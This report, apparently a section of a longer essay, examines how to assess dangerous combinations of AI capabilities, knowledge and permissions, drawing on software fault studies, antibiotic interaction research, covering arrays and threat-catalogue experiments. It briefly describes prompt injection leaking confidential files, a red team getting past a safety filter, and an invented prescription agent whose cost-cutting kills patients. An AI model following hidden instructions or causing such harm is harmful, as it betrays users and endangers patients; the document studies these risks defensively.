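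This is useful evidence, but failure reports are a biased sample. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls contained enough information to count the conditions, and simple failures may be easier to describe. Simple failures are also more likely to happen. If each condition occurs independently in one use out of ten, a fault that needs two conditions will cause a failure about once in 100 uses, and a fault that needs six will cause one about once in a million. After 10,000 uses, the two-condition fault will have caused about 100 failures, while the six-condition fault will have only about a 1% chance of having caused any. The reports would therefore contain mostly simple failures even if the two kinds of fault were equally common in the code. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* describes the evidence as "certainly not conclusive".

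Even taken at face value, the software studies do not justify testing only pairs. Testing pairs would have revealed nearly all the medical device failures but only about half of the engine and interface errors. NIST recommends testing combinations of four to six conditions for strong assurance. Following that advice with the 43 source aspects would mean examining about 7.2 million combinations, from pairs to sets of six.

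### When larger combinations interact more

Failure reports show only what went wrong. Factorial experiments also show which combinations produce nothing unusual, because researchers vary several factors together and measure the result each time. *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application* (Li, 2006) used 113 data sets from published factorial experiments to measure regularities among separate effects and interactions. People who plan such experiments usually expect interactions to become rarer as the number of factors rises.

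But even if a smaller share of triples matters, there could still be more important triples than important pairs, because there are almost 14 times as many triples of aspects in total. If 10% of the pairs and only 2% of the triples mattered, that would be about 90 pairs and 247 triples.

In some systems, interactions also become more common as combinations get larger. For *Prevalence and patterns of higher-order drug interactions in Escherichia coli*, Tekin, White and colleagues (2018) grew a disease-causing strain of *E. coli* with combinations of eight antibiotics, testing each drug at three low doses. There are 56 ways to choose three of the drugs and 27 ways to combine their doses, which gives 1,512 three-drug combinations. Including pairs and sets of four and five drugs, they tested 21,041 combinations in total.

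They used a multiplicative baseline. If two drugs each reduce growth to 90% of normal and do not interact, together they should reduce it to 81%, and a third such drug should bring it down to 72.9%. A "net" interaction is any departure from this prediction. An "emergent" interaction is what remains after subtracting the effects of all the smaller combinations, much like the three-way interaction among reasoning, knowledge and access. For three drugs, where w is growth as a share of normal:

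emergent interaction = w(123) − w(1)w(23) − w(2)w(13) − w(3)w(12) + 2w(1)w(2)w(3)

For example, suppose that drugs 1 and 2 together reduce growth to 60% instead of 81%, while the other two pairs do not interact. Based on the pairs, expected growth with all three drugs is then 0.60 × 0.90 = 54%. If the measured growth is 54%, the three drugs have a net interaction but no emergent one. If it is 65%, they still work better than independent drugs would, but less well than expected from the pairs, so the emergent interaction is antagonistic.

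Tekin and colleagues found that net and emergent interactions both became more frequent as they added drugs. Net interactions shifted toward synergy, meaning that the drugs suppressed growth more than they would if they acted independently, while emergent interactions shifted toward antagonism. Net synergy among three drugs usually came from synergy within a pair.

If AI aspects behaved like these drugs, predictions based on pairs would become less reliable for larger combinations, but would tend to overestimate the harm. Studying pairs would also reveal most of the combinations that are more dangerous than their separate parts. This is fairly encouraging for CARMA's pairwise method, though the analogy is loose.

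Adding a component can reverse an effect. *When more is less* describes tests of 14 antibiotics on three strains of bacteria. In 17% of three-drug combinations, compared with 5% of pairs, adding a drug let the bacteria grow better. Almost all of these three-drug combinations still worked better than any one of their drugs alone, but worse than one of the pairs they contained. The equivalent in AI would be an aspect that makes a dangerous pair safer.

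Microbial communities are another example. *Changes in the genetic requirements for microbial interactions with increasing community complexity* compares the genes that matter to a bacterium when it grows with one other species and when it grows with several. For *E. coli*, 42% of the interactions in the larger community had not appeared with any single partner, and for a second bacterium, 39% had not. Sixty of the interactions *E. coli* had shown with single partners disappeared in the larger community.

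The biological results do not contradict the software studies, because the software studies count the conditions a failure needs, whereas Tekin and colleagues count any sufficiently large departure from the predicted growth, whether or not it has practical importance. The systems also work differently. A software failure that needs two conditions often comes from one "if" instruction inside another, so each further condition requires another branch in the code. By contrast, all the drugs in a combination act on the same cell, where each can change how the others work.

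AI risks probably include both types. An agent leaks private data to an attacker only if it has several particular permissions, which is similar to a software failure. Reasoning, planning and persuasion are part of the same model and affect a wide range of its behavior, so they may be more like drugs in a cell. Data from other fields therefore cannot show what share of the 12,341 triples matters.

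### Covering many pairs with a few tests

Testers don't need a separate test for every combination, because each test sets every factor and therefore covers many combinations at once. A covering array is a set of tests chosen so that every possible setting of any two factors appears in at least one test. The same idea works for three or more factors. Here is a covering array for three permissions of an AI agent:

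| Test | Read private files | Read web pages | Send email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | On | On | Off |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | Off | On | On |

Testing every combination of the three permissions would take eight tests. The four tests cover every combination of on and off for any two permissions, but none has all three on, so they would miss the combination that Willison warns about.

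Covering arrays save much more when there are many factors. For pairs of on-off factors, mathematicians know the exact minimum. According to *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*, Katona and, independently, Kleitman and Spencer showed that the largest number of factors that N tests can cover is:

(N − 1)! / (a! × (N − 1 − a)!), where a is N/2, rounded up

Eight tests can cover every pair of settings for up to 35 on-off aspects, and nine can do so for up to 56, so 43 aspects need nine tests. *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays* (2011) describes the on-off case for pairs as completely solved.

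Dwyer and Stevens (2022) implemented the construction in the mathematics program Sage. In the first of the nine tests, every aspect is off. Each aspect is on in five of the other eight tests, and no two aspects have the same five. There are 56 ways to choose five tests from eight, which is enough for 43 aspects. Any two aspects are both off in the first test. They are both on in at least two of the others, because five plus five is two more than eight. Since their sets of five differ, each is also on in at least one test where the other is off. The nine tests therefore cover all 3,612 settings of the 903 pairs.

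Covering larger combinations or more levels takes more tests. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* gives an array of 13 tests that covers every setting of any three out of ten on-off factors, while testing all combinations would take 1,024. For the device with 20 inputs and ten values each, Kuhn and colleagues report that one program covered all pairs in 180 tests, and they estimate that covering sets of four would take about 20,000. If every AI aspect had nine levels, covering all pairs would take at least 81 tests, because a single pair has 81 settings. NIST notes that the smallest possible number of tests is generally unknown, except for pairs of on-off factors.

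### Why nine tests would not be enough for AI

The nine tests would require nine versions of the AI system, each with a specific set of aspects. One might need to keep its goals over time but have no awareness of its situation, and another might need the reverse. Nobody can make those changes to a finished model. This limit applies to 37 of the 43 aspects, because capabilities and most domain knowledge are built into the model. Of the 903 pairs, 496 consist of two capabilities.

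The results would also be hard to interpret. A software test normally has a known correct output, which testers call an oracle, but if an AI agent sends an unexpected email, someone has to decide whether this was harmful, careless or reasonable. Each test also has to be run more than once, because the same model can behave differently each time. If a pair of aspects leads to harm in 5% of runs, testers need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once. Nine tests would then require 531 runs.

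If harm occurs, testers still have to find its cause. In each of the last eight tests, about 27 of the 43 aspects would be on, and these form about 350 pairs. A third aspect could also keep the tests from revealing a dangerous pair. For example, as few as two of the nine tests may give an agent both the skill and the tools to steal data, and it might do nothing in either if both happen to have strict access controls.

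The order of events can also matter. Kuhn and colleagues warn that their approach may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, as AI agents often do. For example, an agent that reads a stranger's message before it opens a confidential file can follow instructions hidden in the message to reveal the file's contents. If it reads the message afterwards and no longer has the contents, it can't reveal them. A covering array would list the same permissions in both cases.

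The most serious objection to testing only pairs is that the few failures it misses could account for most of the harm. Suppose that 97 failures need at most two conditions and cost $1 million each, while three failures need three conditions and cost $1 billion each. Testing all pairs would catch 97% of the failures but only about 3% of the losses. A software company may be satisfied with that, but risk assessors deal with harms that range from one death to hundreds of millions, so the rarity of dangerous triples is not a good reason to ignore them.

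### Affordances can be tested exhaustively

Affordances are different because a company can change most of them without altering the model. PRA for AI lists six: system cybersecurity, release process, tool accessibility, access control, speed and scale, and resource access. With two settings for each, there are 2^6 = 64 configurations. Testing each configuration 59 times would take 3,776 runs, far fewer than the 628,653 samples in the UK AI Security Institute's study. The results would be enough to calculate the interaction for every pair and triple of affordances, and to find any harm that required four or more.

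Some of the six aspects are easier to change in a test than others. Testers can remove a tool, tighten permissions, or limit an agent's spending and number of copies. They can test weaker cybersecurity in an isolated environment. The release process is harder to test because a company cannot publish a model and then take it back. It can imitate part of a public release by letting testers modify the model, but this will not show what thousands of strangers would think of doing.

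Six on-off settings are also crude, because "tool accessibility" alone could cover email, a web browser, a payment system and many other tools. A company whose agent has ten separate permissions would have 1,024 configurations to test, which would take about 60,000 runs. LogiGear Magazine's array would cover every triple of permissions in 13 configurations, which would take 767 runs. At least one of the 13 would let the agent read private data, read outside text and send messages, so the company would have a good chance of discovering a leak even if it didn't know about Willison's warning.

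If permissions are easy to change, choosing them at random for each run may be better than using a covering array. In 767 random runs, any setting of three permissions would appear about 96 times on average, compared with a guaranteed minimum of 59 in the array. Any setting of four would also appear about 48 times on average. Random runs would also combine each triple with many different settings of the other permissions, so one strict control would be less likely to hide a problem. A covering array is more useful when each configuration takes a long time to set up.

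Tests of this kind also reduce the need to list capabilities. A model has all its skills and knowledge available in every run, so testers don't have to combine them on paper. The 4,960 triples of capabilities matter mainly for predicting what a later version might do, and the company would have to repeat the tests on that version.

However, the tests can reveal a dangerous combination only if the tasks give the model a reason to use it. Suppose a model could break into a company by persuading an employee to share a password and then exploiting a flaw in the network. If every task involves sorting files, the model may never do this in any of the 64 configurations. Someone has to think of tasks that would lead the model to use such combinations, even though testers can go through all the affordances mechanically.

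## Whether catalogues of threats can stand in for enumeration

Testers can work through every combination of a few permissions, but not thousands of three-way combinations that involve capabilities or knowledge. For combinations of three or more aspects, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend "cataloging known and ideated threats rather than exhaustive iteration over the space". An ideated threat is one that people have imagined but not yet observed. The recommendation is a single sentence, so assessors have to decide how many threats are enough.

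An assessor who enumerates takes each of the 12,341 triples of aspects in turn and asks what the three could do together. It is much faster to build a catalogue by picking threats and asking which aspects each one needs, but this depends on somebody having thought of each threat.

### Starting from the harm

Backward chaining starts with a harm and works back to the aspects it requires. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of society-wide manipulation. This would require advanced psychological modeling, which in turn would require sophisticated reasoning and knowledge of human behavior. Fault trees are useful here because they also start with the accident. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend working in both directions, partly because backward chaining can reveal pathways that an assessor missed when working forward from the aspects.

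Suppose a team lists 30 serious harms and finds five pathways to each. It could take two hours to study each of the 150 pathways and finish in 300 hours, about a tenth of the time it would need to give every triple 15 minutes. The team also doesn't have to decide in advance how many aspects to combine, since one harm may need two aspects and another five. But it never looks at most of the triples, because no harm on its list leads back to them, and some of those triples could be dangerous in ways the team did not think of.

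Some evidence from the car industry suggests that starting with the most important assets helps analysts find serious threats. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Finding security threats that matter*, studied 15 people at two automotive companies. At each company, two teams analyzed the same system. One used STRIDE, a Microsoft method in which analysts check each component for six types of threat, such as tampering and denial of service. The other used eSTRIDE, a variant in which analysts first decide which assets most need protection and then follow those assets through the system. For example, if the main concern about a truck's software updates is tampering, the analysts follow the software from the server to the truck and can skip threats to its secrecy.

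The teams found about the same number of threats with either method in the time available, but the eSTRIDE teams found twice as many high-priority ones, while the STRIDE teams found more of medium and low priority. With only four teams, differences in skill could explain part of this result. eSTRIDE also relies on the assumption that the serious threats lie along the paths of assets that the analysts already consider important. Tuma and colleagues did not test this assumption, though they saw nothing that contradicted it.

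### What an entry contains

A catalogue entry needs the same documentation as any other scenario in CARMA's log. An entry for a combination of aspects also needs to specify how strong each one has to be and what would break the chain. The invented example below concerns an AI agent that manages prescriptions for a group of hospitals.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | Patients suffer dangerous drug reactions, and at least 20 die within a year (severity 2) |
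| Aspects required | Planning, knowledge of pharmacology, and permission to change prescriptions |
| Level of planning | The agent can complete a cost-cutting project that involves thousands of prescriptions |
| Level of knowledge | It can find cheaper drugs for the same illness, but often overlooks how they react with a patient's other medicines |
| Level of access | It can change a prescription without a pharmacist's approval |
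| Pathway | A manager asks the agent to reduce drug costs. It switches many patients to cheaper drugs, and some of these react with other medicines. Doctors mistake the reactions for symptoms of illness, so the agent continues |
| Evidence | Imagined scenario; nobody has tested any of the steps |
| What would break the chain | A pharmacist checks each change, or separate software blocks dangerous combinations of drugs |
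| When to review | The agent gets a new model or new permissions, or a hospital reports a similar error |

The harm requires all three aspects. Without permission to change prescriptions, the agent could only suggest changes, although a pharmacist who approved every suggestion without reading it would in effect give the agent that permission. An agent that planned badly might change a few prescriptions before somebody noticed, but it would not change thousands.

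The required knowledge has an upper limit as well as a lower one. An agent that knew no pharmacology would choose substitutes that any nurse would question, while an agent with expert knowledge would avoid the dangerous ones. If the entry gave only a minimum level, an assessor would wrongly apply it to the expert agent. Catalogues should therefore give a range for any aspect that is most dangerous at intermediate levels.

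Assessors can improve their evidence one step at a time. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a red team that gets past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, which can serve as partial evidence for one step of a longer pathway. Here, the hospitals could give the agent old prescriptions and count how often it proposes an unsafe substitute. This would replace a guess about that step with a measurement, but it would not show whether doctors would recognize the reactions.

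Assessors can also reuse an entry. To assess another hospital's agent, they only have to compare its planning, knowledge and permissions with the levels in the table. If this takes two minutes per entry, they can check 150 entries in five hours, whereas they have to start enumeration again for every system. This only works if somebody keeps the entries current. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest that organizations decide in advance what will trigger a new assessment, such as a major model update or the discovery of a new exploit, and name someone to start it.

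### What the existing databases record

Assessors can start from existing lists of threats. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest adapting lists of cyberattacks, consulting catalogues of AI hazards in fields such as finance and biosecurity, and searching general databases of AI risks and incidents. They also recommend collecting ideas from experts, people affected by the system, and language models, as long as a person reviews the models' output.

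MITRE ATT&CK sorts cyberattackers' techniques by purpose and records which groups have used them. Its companion ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems and includes case studies that describe an attack step by step. Both therefore contain combinations of attackers' actions, but an assessor still has to work out which capabilities, knowledge and access an AI system would need to carry out each action.

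The largest general list is the MIT AI Risk Repository. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe how they compiled this database of 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. They classify each risk by whether an AI system or a person causes it, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. They also assign each risk to one of seven domains, such as misinformation.

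An assessor can use these categories to find risks such as unintentional harms that AI systems cause after deployment. It would be much harder to find every risk that requires both planning and access to prescriptions. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* explains how the database is organized and mentions no field for conditions that must hold together. One of the database's 24 subdomains, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", covers deception, persuasion, cyber-offense and several other capabilities, but its definition does not specify which are dangerous in combination. Another covers interactions among several AI systems. Some of the underlying frameworks, including Chin's, describe whole pathways, so an assessor may find a combination by following an entry back to its source.

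The repository is most useful as a starting list of harms for backward chaining. Its size is a poor guide to how complete it is, because many entries probably overlap. Slattery and colleagues observe that different frameworks use different words for the same concerns.

The repository's growth is also hard to interpret. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version contained about 770 categories of risk from 43 frameworks, or about 18 per framework. The nine frameworks added in December 2025 contributed about 200, or about 22 each. The lack of a decline suggests that researchers are not running out of new risks, unless most of the additions restate old risks in new words.

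An advantage of incident databases is that they describe reported events. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) combined 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. They used language models to extract what organizations did after each incident, such as restricting a product or denying responsibility, and classified 6,893 entries.

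A similar program could look for the conditions that led to each incident, but it might not find much. Popchanovska and colleagues represent each entry by a single media article, and a journalist who reports a chatbot's mistake is unlikely to list the chatbot's permissions. The Hugging Face investigation showed how much detail is needed to tell which conditions mattered. For assessors who want to study combinations, a few thorough investigations are therefore more useful than thousands of short reports.

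### Experiments with catalogues

The best experiment on threat catalogues comes from air traffic management. *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls in Security Risk Assessment* (De Gramatica, Labunets et al., 2015) compared security experts who had no catalogue with non-experts who had one, and reported that their results were of the same quality. Labunets's doctoral thesis gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment, and its figures support a more cautious conclusion.

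The participants, 15 professionals from Italian companies, had two days to assess the security of a remote control tower, where air traffic controllers watch the runway through cameras instead of a window. Labunets had two independent experts rate the threats that each participant identified, from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), rather than simply counting them, because anyone with a catalogue could copy dozens of irrelevant threats.

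| Participants | Number of people | Average rating of threats |
|---|---|---|
| Security knowledge, no catalogue | 5 | 2.80 |
| Catalogue, no security knowledge | 6 | 2.50 |
| Security knowledge and a catalogue | 4 | 4.12 |

The non-experts with a catalogue scored slightly lower than the experts without one. A test of whether the two groups were within 0.7 points of each other was inconclusive (p = 0.15), so the claim of equal quality is too strong. Experts did much better with a catalogue than without one (p = 0.02), which is a clearer result, though this comparison involves only nine people.

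The table has three of the four results needed to calculate an interaction. If x is the average rating that people with neither security knowledge nor a catalogue would have received, then:

interaction = 4.12 − 2.50 − 2.80 + x = x − 1.18

The lowest possible rating is 1, so the interaction is positive unless both judges would have rated these people close to that. Expertise and catalogues therefore probably reinforce each other. Labunets also cites an earlier study of software requirements in which a catalogue combined with a systematic method worked significantly better than either one alone. A company that buys a catalogue so it can do without experts may lose most of the benefit.

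A longer catalogue is not necessarily better. In a separate experiment, Labunets gave nine pairs of students one of two catalogues for the same task. One listed 32 threats specific to air traffic, and the other listed 621 general threats over about 2,500 pages. Average ratings were similar (3.33 for the short catalogue and 3.08 for the long one), but the students considered the short one more useful. One of the professionals, who had no catalogue, noticed that neighbors with the long one got lost in it and came up "always with the same two or three items". Assessors who face 1,725 AI risks could easily do the same, so they need a good way to filter the list.

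### Checking components or pairs

Two other experiments compared analysing components one at a time with analysing them in pairs. In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) divided 110 master's students into 27 teams, which looked for threats to a home monitoring system. Fourteen teams examined each component, such as a smoke sensor, by itself. The other 13 examined pairs of communicating components, such as the sensor and the device that receives its data.

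The teams that examined single components found 62% of the threats, while those that examined pairs found 49%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.028). The single-component teams also found more correct threats per hour (4.35 compared with 3.27), but this difference could be due to chance. Tuma and Scandariato suggest that the pair method may have been too complicated. Its reference table matches situations to types of threat in 72 ways, compared with 20 for single components.

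In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated the comparison with 45 students. This time the teams that examined pairs did slightly better, but the difference was not significant, and the results were too uncertain to show that the methods were equally good. Mbaka and Tuma measured how quickly and accurately the teams worked, but not what share of the threats they missed, so the replication does not confirm or contradict the main finding from 2018.

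These results raise a concern about workload, but they do not show that CARMA's pairwise step is a waste of time. In CARMA's method, assessors examine pairs after single aspects, whereas each student team used only one of the two approaches. A pair in STRIDE consists of two components that exchange data, whereas a pair in CARMA's method may be two abilities of the same model. Most importantly, the students received credit for every threat, including those that involved only one component. A better test would use a fictional AI system with several hidden dangers that each require three aspects. Researchers would give some teams a catalogue, ask others to go through as many triples as they could in the same time, and count how many of the dangers each team found.

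### Threats that nobody has thought of

The main objection to catalogues is that they direct assessors toward familiar threats. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may anchor on predefined categories and examples, and so overlook risks that are harder to imagine. Their table of known and unknown risks gives an example of an "unknown unknown" that no catalogue could include, because it is a new kind of failure caused by a complex combination of factors that nobody anticipated.

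In the air traffic experiment, one judge called a participant's analysis excellent because it was the only one with a threat specific to air traffic, that aircraft might come too close to each other. The ratings imply that this participant was a security expert with a catalogue. The catalogue evidently did not prevent the participant from thinking of the most important danger, but nine other people also had catalogues, and in the judge's view none of them identified a threat specific to air traffic.

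Enumeration guarantees that an assessor looks at each combination, but the assessor still has to imagine the harm it could cause. Someone who has already read 7,000 mostly harmless triples may well miss a dangerous one.

Examining a random sample of triples would be a quicker way to check what a catalogue misses. If 1% of all triples were dangerous and missing from the catalogue, a team that examined 200 random ones would have an 87% chance of finding at least one of them. At 15 minutes per triple, the sample would take 50 hours. If the team found none, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of all triples were dangerous and missing. That could still be as many as 185 triples, and the calculation assumes that the team would recognize any dangerous triple it examined.

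Assessors can also reduce anchoring by listing their own ideas before they open the catalogue. One security expert in Labunets's study advised working from experience first, then using the catalogue to catch anything forgotten. Novices in the study preferred to start with the catalogue, so they may be more prone to anchoring. Inviting outside experts helps for a similar reason, as long as they write down their own ideas before seeing the catalogue. A hospital pharmacist, for example, might immediately think of the prescription scenario, which a team of computer scientists might never consider.

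### Using AI to look for combinations

Language models could greatly reduce the work of enumeration. Suppose a model reads all 12,341 triples, of which 1% are dangerous, and flags 90% of the dangerous ones but also 10% of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous triples | Harmless triples |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 111 | 1,222 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 10,996 |

Only about one in 12 flagged triples would be dangerous, so people would still have to review them. At 15 minutes each, this would take about 333 hours, compared with 3,085 hours for all the triples. But the model would miss 12 dangerous triples, and these might be the least familiar ones. Asking the same model again would not help much if it lacked the knowledge to recognize them. Wisakanto and colleagues are right to recommend that people review a model's ideas, but reviewers can find what the model missed only if they also check some of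 the triples it did not flag.

A more direct method is to let an AI agent try different sets of tools in an isolated environment while another program records any harm. The Hugging Face breach was an unintended demonstration that agents can find combinations their developer had evidently not planned for.

For tools and permissions, automated search considerably weakens the case for relying on a manually written catalogue. But a company using such a search has to define harm well enough for a program to detect it. In the prescription example, a program that checked only whether the agent had reduced costs would record a success.

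The case for catalogues remains stronger for capabilities, because nobody can run next year's model today. Assessors who want to know what a better planner might do with the same permissions have to reason about it. The company also needs somewhere to record what it finds in its searches, including the levels and conditions involved, so that it can check the next system against those findings. Automated search may make catalogues more useful, because more of their entries will describe observed behavior.

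### Connecting the entries

Wisakanto and colleagues propose a shared knowledge base of AI risk pathways that would combine incident reports, risk registers and earlier assessment results. It would record the capabilities behind each pathway, any documented interactions, and suitable ways to assess them. This would fill the main gap in the existing databases. But a detailed public list of dangerous combinations could also help attackers. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend removing new information that would be hazardous to release from published case studies, and the same rule would make sense for the knowledge base.

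The knowledge base would include partial pathways as well as complete ones. One entry might end with an agent obtaining an administrator's password, and another might begin with an agent that has administrator access and end with the loss of a company's backups. A program could join the two entries to suggest a threat that neither describes in full. A person would then have to check that they fit together, since the password might be for a different system.

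Wisakanto and colleagues suggest using hypergraphs to represent combinations of three or more aspects. In an ordinary graph, each line connects two points, so an analyst linking planning, pharmacology and permission to change prescriptions would draw a triangle. That triangle could mean either that each pair is dangerous or that only all three together are. A hypergraph link can connect any number of points, so the analyst can record the triple as one link and leave the harmless pairs unconnected.

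This would let assessors search a large catalogue for routes that pass through several combinations. A company could also find the permission that appears in the most routes and restrict it first. Wisakanto and colleagues present both the knowledge base and the hypergraphs as future work. Even a complete version could only find new routes between aspects and harms that somebody had already entered, so assessors would still need to look for missing harms.
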